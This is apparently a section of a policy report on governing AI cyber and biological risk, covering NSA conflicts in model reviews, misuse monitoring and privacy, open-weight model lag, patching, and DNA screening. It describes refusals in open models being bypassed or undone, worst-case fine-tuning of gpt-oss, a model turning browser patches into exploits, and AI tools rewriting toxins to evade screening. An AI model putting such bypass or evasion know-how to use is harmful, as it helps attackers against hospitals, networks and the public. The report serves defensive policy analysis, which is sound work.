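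In 2017 hackers published a tool, widely attributed to the NSA, that exploited a flaw in Windows. Within weeks, attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had already released a fix, but many organizations had not installed it.

The US government has an interagency process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret, and the NSA serves as its secretariat. Because the August framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether flaws discovered during a review go through that process. There is no public evidence that the NSA has withheld a flaw found this way. The agency also has some of the best hackers in the country, so excluding it would make the tests worse. Representative Lori Trahan proposes putting a civilian agency in charge, which would still let the NSA advise. Britain is closer to this arrangement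 because UK AISI belongs to a civilian department, although the NCSC, which uses its findings, is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

### The cost to users' privacy

Safeguards against misuse depend on monitoring users' accounts, so a developer may learn about a customer's illness, legal troubles or political plans. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't write in an email. As part of the settlement over Fable 5, Anthropic also promised to tell the government quickly about patterns of misuse. Such reports can describe a technique without naming anyone, but a report about a suspect has to name that person.

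False alarms do more harm when they trigger a police report than when they only block a request. The hypothetical service described earlier, which used two successive checks, wrongly blocked about 1,000 requests a day while stopping 81 malicious ones. A user who is wrongly blocked is annoyed and tries again. If the service reported every blocked request to the police, more than nine in ten reports would concern someone harmless, perhaps a virologist or a novelist. The police would then have little time to investigate the malicious requests.

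A developer's monitoring of its customers can also give a government information it would otherwise need a warrant to get. American courts generally allow a private company to search its own service and report what it finds, but constitutional limits on searches can apply if the company acts as the government's agent. A developer that monitors its customers because officials have hinted at an export order is somewhere between these two cases. It would be safer for developers to have people review suspected cases, report individuals only when there is a specific and serious threat, and publish the number of reports each year.

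### Remedies and where they exist

Most of the proposed remedies already exist somewhere, though rarely in the arrangements that need them most.

| Remedy | Where it exists | Where it is missing or weak |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limits on what officials learn | Executive Order 14409 calls for protecting developers' confidential information | No published limit on the NSA's own use of flaws it finds |
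| Separating testing from operations | UK AISI; CAISI, in part | The NSA's role under the order |
| Published criteria | State disclosure laws; the EU's AI Act | The August framework; export-control letters |
| Appeal | The EU's AI Act; state penalties, which require a lawsuit | Export-control letters allow no hearing beforehand |
| Independent boards | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust; board committees promised in the White House accord | No dedicated board for government reviews of models |
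| Legislative oversight | Notice to Congress of designations under § 3252 | The notice can omit important facts |
| Expiry dates | Emergency orders proposed in the FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's designation; export-control letters |

Purpose limits and separation address the NSA's conflict most directly. An agency could agree to send every flaw it discovers in a review to the software's maker unless officials outside the NSA approve an exception. Outsiders could not easily check whether the agency kept this promise, so an inspector with the right clearance would have to do it. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that federally funded research centers assess the evaluations, and those centers would have people who could do this work.

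In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) offers safeguards against capture by companies. He proposes a government clearinghouse that would receive reports about dangerous capabilities in models developers use internally and pass them to working groups independent of the companies. Developers' staff could join these groups in rotation, subject to recusal rules. The clearinghouse would publish a measure of how fast capabilities were advancing. It could depart from this measure when setting requirements, but would have to discuss it publicly, which would leave officials some judgment while making favoritism easier to spot. Requirements would grow with a developer's capability and reach, to spare small and open-source projects.

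His proposal has its own conflict of interest, because BIS would receive the reports and can also restrict a model's export. After what happened in June, a developer might prefer not to tell BIS anything.

An appeal is of little use if the same officials decide it. The US Department of Defense upheld its own supply chain risk designation of Anthropic in June, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026), and Anthropic complained that it should have been told sooner. Review by a judge is better, but the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, so the company lost business for months before any ruling. A hearing within days would protect a developer far more than a thorough judgment six months later.

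Independent boards are vulnerable to interference, and fixed terms protect their members only if courts enforce them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American surveillance programs, lost its quorum in January 2025 when President Trump removed its Democratic members.

Congress is harder to dismiss. The law required Hegseth to notify congressional committees of his designation, but his letters did not describe any milder measures the department had considered. Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* also reports that Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests for information and to work with it on them. Many developers are federal contractors, so this could slow an inquiry into their dealings with the government. From January, though, Democratic committee chairs will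 be able to issue subpoenas and hold hearings on the August framework without the president's signature.

Expiry dates would be the easiest remedy to add. The designation of Anthropic is permanent, and the export-control letter had no end date either, so officials had no duty to explain why the danger persisted. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would have to make a new finding every 90 days. But the protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lapsed for several weeks in 2025 because Congress failed to renew them in time. Expiry dates therefore suit emergency orders better than they suit legal protections that companies rely on every day.

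## Open-weight and foreign models, and defence as an alternative

Inspectors, appeals and expiry dates can improve a government's dealings only with the developers it can reach. If Anthropic and OpenAI restrict a capability, and a few months later anyone can download a similar model from a Chinese company, the public may have put up with the restriction for little benefit. Uren (2026) made this argument in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* in June, while Anthropic's newest models were under export controls. He was commenting on a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands.

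Recent crime partly supports his view, since attackers using ARTEX mostly chose Chinese models. But a delay of a few months could still be valuable if defenders use it well.

### Safeguards on published weights

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up most safeguards. People with a copy can often undo the trained refusals that remain. Some open models have weak safeguards even before anyone alters them. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers easily bypassed its refusals. When UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits, according to The Decoder.

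A developer therefore has to assess an open model as if its safeguards were already gone. OpenAI did this in 2025 with its open-weight gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, it used tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, it used capture-the-flag exercises. The altered model still did worse than o3, an earlier closed model from OpenAI. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase biological risk but would not significantly advance what the best models could do.

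This is a sensible test, and other developers of open models could use it too. But it measures what one company's researchers could achieve in 2025, whereas attackers can keep a copy of the model for years and combine it with better tools. The comparison with existing models also becomes less reassuring each time another open model comes out.

Researchers have also tried to build safeguards that survive tampering. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that two published methods failed after small changes to the attack. Filtering the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed documents about dual-use biology before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of hazardous text, over ten times as much as earlier methods withstood. The researchers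 saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. They were also less than a hundredth the size of the largest open models, so the method may not work as well on frontier models.

EU law covers open models too, but *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) finds significant gaps in how the AI Act and its code of practice deal with them.

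### How far open models lag behind

The research organization Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026. It combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open model then available and found the last date on which the leading model's score was not significantly higher.

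That method resolves uncertainty in favour of open models. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months. The true gap may be even larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and developers of closed models don't always release their best models.

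AISI tested two Chinese models on hacking and in July 2026 published a range of four to seven months for their lag behind closed models. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on the simulated attack.

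The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025, so it appeared to be shrinking. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer, October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks. The two organizations use different tests, so these figures do not establish a trend.

AISI did not tune the open models for its tests and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It had few simulated networks to test them on, and it warns against applying the results to other fields, such as biology. The results also do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. If they did so on the same schedule, an open equivalent would have been due between August and November 2026. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for hacking when it came out, but that it was significantly weaker than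 the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 then did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this gap. A model trained on a closed model's answers can learn little from them about exploits if the closed model refuses to write any. If so, safeguards on American models also hold back some foreign ones, which weakens the objection that restrictions at home achieve nothing.

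Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. That would help someone looking for easy targets among thousands of organizations, though not against a network the model cannot handle.

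### What a five-month lead is worth

Suppose 10,000 critical systems contain flaws that only a new, restricted model can find. Defenders get the model immediately, and fixes are ready the same day. An open model with the same ability comes out five months later. Each month, operators patch a fixed share of the systems that are still exposed.

A survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives a rough idea of that share. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that 45 percent of the IT service providers surveyed took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. If 45 percent of systems are still exposed after three months, operators patch about 23 percent of the remaining unpatched systems each month (1 − 0.45^(1/3) ≈ 0.23). The table also shows a slower and a faster rate.

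| Remaining systems patched each month | Exposed after 4 months | After 5 months | After 6 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,561 | 5,905 | 5,314 | 4,783 |
| 23% | 3,515 | 2,707 | 2,084 | 1,605 |
| 40% | 1,296 | 778 | 467 | 280 |

At the middle rate, a five-month lead protects nearly three quarters of the systems. A sixth month would protect another 623 and a seventh another 479, so each extra month protects fewer than the one before. An extra month also protects fewer systems when operators patch very quickly, because few remain exposed, or very slowly, because they patch few in a month.

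Faster patching can reduce exposure more than a longer delay. If operators patched 33 percent of the remaining systems each month instead of 23 percent, only 1,350 would still be exposed after five months. At 23 percent, reaching that number would take more than two and a half months longer.

The lead also shrinks if defenders have to wait for access. CISA waited about two months for full access to Mythos Preview. In this example, a two-month wait would leave 4,565 systems exposed when the open model arrived, compared with all 10,000 if defenders had no early access.

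Fixes work less well in practice than the example suggests. By November, maintainers of open-source software had fixed only about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them through Anthropic's scanning. A published fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported on October 29 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, for about $1,000 each.

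An attacker therefore may not need to wait for an open model that can find the flaws unaided, because once the fixes are public, a weaker model may be enough to attack systems that haven't installed them. The five months protect best against attacks on undisclosed flaws.

### The case for openness

Open weights have benefits for defenders too. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. AISI also points out that nobody can change or withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded. When the US government issued its export order, businesses that relied on Fable 5 lost access to it in an evening, whereas users of a downloaded model would have kept theirs.

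Researchers need access to weights for some safety work. Open weights also let small companies build products without depending on a few large developers, which keeps prices down and makes it harder for those developers to dictate terms. A rule against publishing weights would benefit the largest closed developers, so officials should be careful about taking their advice on it.

In July 2024, the Commerce Department's NTIA recommended that the US government not restrict open model weights for the time being. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, so it advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence of the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

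Princeton CITP (2024), a university center for technology policy, gave NIST similar advice that September. It recommended that developers compare a new model with the models and other tools people already had. If the added risk was low, it said, developers should consider helping likely targets defend themselves instead of delaying the release.

Both recommendations were reasonable in 2024, when no model could complete UK AISI's expert-level hacking exercises. Open models have since become much better at hacking, and many of the best are now Chinese. President Trump revoked the executive order that commissioned NTIA's report, and his administration's 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged open models. The government's 2026 review framework does not cover them. CAISI and UK AISI monitor open models, but the US government has not said publicly what result would make it act.

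A ban on publishing the weights of powerful American models would do little about Chinese models and might send more users to them. A developer could instead offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights after defenders have had a few months to prepare. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 before it published the weights, so some delay is evidently commercially possible. Such a delay makes more sense for hacking than for biology, where a few months may not be enough to prepare.

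### Chinese rules and the US-China dialogue

China regulates AI services fairly strictly, but mostly for reasons other than dual-use risk. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require many companies to pass a security assessment before offering services to the Chinese public, with much of the focus on forbidden content. The measures don't cover services offered only outside China, so they do little to stop a criminal abroad who has downloaded a Chinese model. In 2025 a state standards committee published a governance framework that warns that AI could help people make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and discusses the risks of open models, but the framework is not legally binding.

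Chinese developers have also made safety pledges. In May 2024, Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Seoul pledge to publish a frontier safety framework, but none of the 12 frameworks METR counted in December 2025 came from a Chinese company. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, committed through an industry alliance to test their models for dangers and maintain safety teams. The joint test of Kimi K3 suggests that general safety commitments have not led every Chinese developer to block help with hacking.

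The Chinese government has its own reasons to want better safeguards, since criminals can use a downloaded model against Chinese hospitals as easily as American ones, and an epidemic would not stop at a border. After a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios and Reuters reported. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An incident channel would help most after something had gone wrong. To reduce misuse beforehand, the two governments would have to discuss more specific measures, such as pre-release tests of whether open models can help with biological weapons.

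The CHINA FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), introduced on October 1 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota, would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. The better argument for the ban is that the models might contain security flaws or hidden behavior, not that they would send data to China, because an agency can run a model on its own computers without sending any data there. The bill would protect agencies from those flaws and behaviors, but attackers could still use the same models.

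### Faster patching

Since attackers will eventually get capable models, many experts want to put more effort into strengthening potential targets. This approach, which Narayanan and Kapoor favour in *AI as Normal Technology*, works whichever model an attacker uses.

For computer networks, that mostly means patching sooner, and operators are already struggling to keep up. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in its October 2026 update, compared with nearly 1,000 in September, which was about ten times the usual number, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Microsoft attributed the increase to finding bugs with AI. Operators have to test and install these fixes without breaking anything people rely on. Help Net Security reports that in organizations with at least 5,000 staff, almost half of security teams dismiss or postpone findings before fully checking them,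 because they lack the time.

Australia's cyber agency has seen most exploitation occur within two weeks of a patch or advice on a flaw, and some within 48 hours, according to iTnews' *Silverstripe patches critical flaws that let attackers take over CMS sites*. Software makers can help by warning users before they release a patch. The same article reports that Silverstripe, which makes software for running websites, did this five days before it published fixes for two critical flaws, so that its users could have developers ready.

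Operators could also fix the most urgent flaws first. By late October, CISA had listed only 26 of the more than 4,000 flaws Microsoft disclosed in 2026 as actively exploited. Operators could postpone fixing most of the others if they knew in advance which flaws attackers would choose, but CISA lists a flaw only after attacks have begun.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 created a clearinghouse to help with this problem. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on July 14, 2026. According to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026), its functions include coordinating searches for vulnerabilities, checking that the flaws are real, deciding which to fix first and distributing patches. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, quotes an official saying that engineers from industry and government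 would work on this together, and that the project would keep participants from wasting resources on the same vulnerabilities.

Such duplication is a real problem, as VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's findings showed, and several companies may now be scanning the same open-source software.

Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The missing detail on data protection is worrying because a list of unpatched flaws in banks and power companies would be very useful to anyone who stole it. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* adds that the main legal protections for companies that share such information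 were authorized only until September 30.

The White House declined to name the participating companies and described them only in general terms, so outsiders can't easily judge what the clearinghouse has achieved. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought that the government's promises were overblown but that the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. A regular count of flaws received, confirmed and fixed, like the one Anthropic publishes, would show whether the experts were right.

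### Money and tools for defenders

Small organizations often lack the staff to install patches, even when the patches are well prioritized. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that Congress fund help for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. It also recommends requiring, or at least strongly encouraging, thorough checks of government and civilian networks.

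OpenAI has made similar proposals and paid for some of the work. Its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April, is a plan to give more defenders access to AI tools. In June the company shifted its emphasis from finding flaws to repairing them. Its *Daybreak* (2026) reports that its models had produced patches for critical vulnerabilities in major browsers and in the FreeBSD and Linux operating systems.

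In September OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidized model access, training and technical support, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Local governments, water systems, electricity providers and regional banks are among those eligible for access. By comparison, a Senate proposal from November would raise CISA's annual budget by about $77 million, to roughly $2.68 billion, according to MeriTalk.

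The two figures aren't directly comparable, since much of OpenAI's contribution is its own product, while CISA's budget pays for staff. If a town's water company comes to rely on subsidized access, OpenAI can later raise the price or end the subsidy. Public funding for people who can install updates would be less exposed to a company's change of plans.

### Why defenders still need developers

Strengthening targets works much better with developers' help, though it is sometimes presented as an alternative to dealing with them. Princeton CITP, which wanted more attention to the places where attackers strike, asked developers to give makers of critical software early access to models. OpenAI makes a similar argument about a "defender's window", a narrowing opportunity to fix weaknesses before attackers find them. Defenders could use open models instead, but attackers would have the same models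 from the day of release.

Executive Order 14409 connects the two approaches by including both the clearinghouse and early access for trusted partners, as Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) explains. An earlier draft included a 90-day government review. David Sacks praised the change to 30 days because developers could then take part without delaying their releases.

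But the delay gives defenders time. If trusted partners got a model one month before the public, 7,700 of the 10,000 systems in the example would still be exposed at its public release. With three months, 4,565 would be. A developer that fears losing customers to a rival may not offer the longer period voluntarily. Senator Mark Warner told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in June that a purely voluntary regime would put the banking system and national security at risk, FedScoop reports.

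Early access requires governments, developers and defenders to work together over time, but it doesn't necessarily require a license for every model. An agreed minimum period of early access for defenders might be enough for most models with strong hacking abilities.

### DNA screening and slower defenses in biology

A few months' lead in cybersecurity can have a lasting benefit because a patched flaw stays patched. People's immune systems can't be updated the way software can. Covid vaccines were developed in record time, yet the US first authorized one about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. That is longer than any of the lags estimated for open models.

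One faster defence is to make the materials harder to obtain. Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies. In synthesis screening, the company compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences and, if an order looks suspicious, checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. This works whether the customer got help from a closed model, an open one or a textbook.

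Under a 2024 framework, the US government asked federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. It didn't cover privately funded buyers, who are more likely to cause trouble. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

AI can also help people get around screening. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI design tools could rewrite the sequences of toxins so that screening software often missed them. They worked with the software's makers on an update, and the updated programs caught on average about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work as toxins. The researchers told the affected companies and the government before publishing, much as security researchers do with software flaws.

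Screening can be improved quickly, but it helps only if suppliers adopt it, and a determined person could look for a supplier that hasn't. It also doesn't stop people from collecting a pathogen from nature. Other defences, such as better ventilation and stockpiles of protective equipment, take years to build.

The objection about open weights therefore has different consequences in the two fields. In cybersecurity, governments can accept that restrictions are temporary and use the time to repair software. In biology, a temporary restriction postpones the danger but leaves people almost as vulnerable when it ends. There is a stronger case for testing open models before publication and filtering their training data, and for asking Chinese developers to do the same, because nobody can recall the weights once a dangerous ability is discovered.
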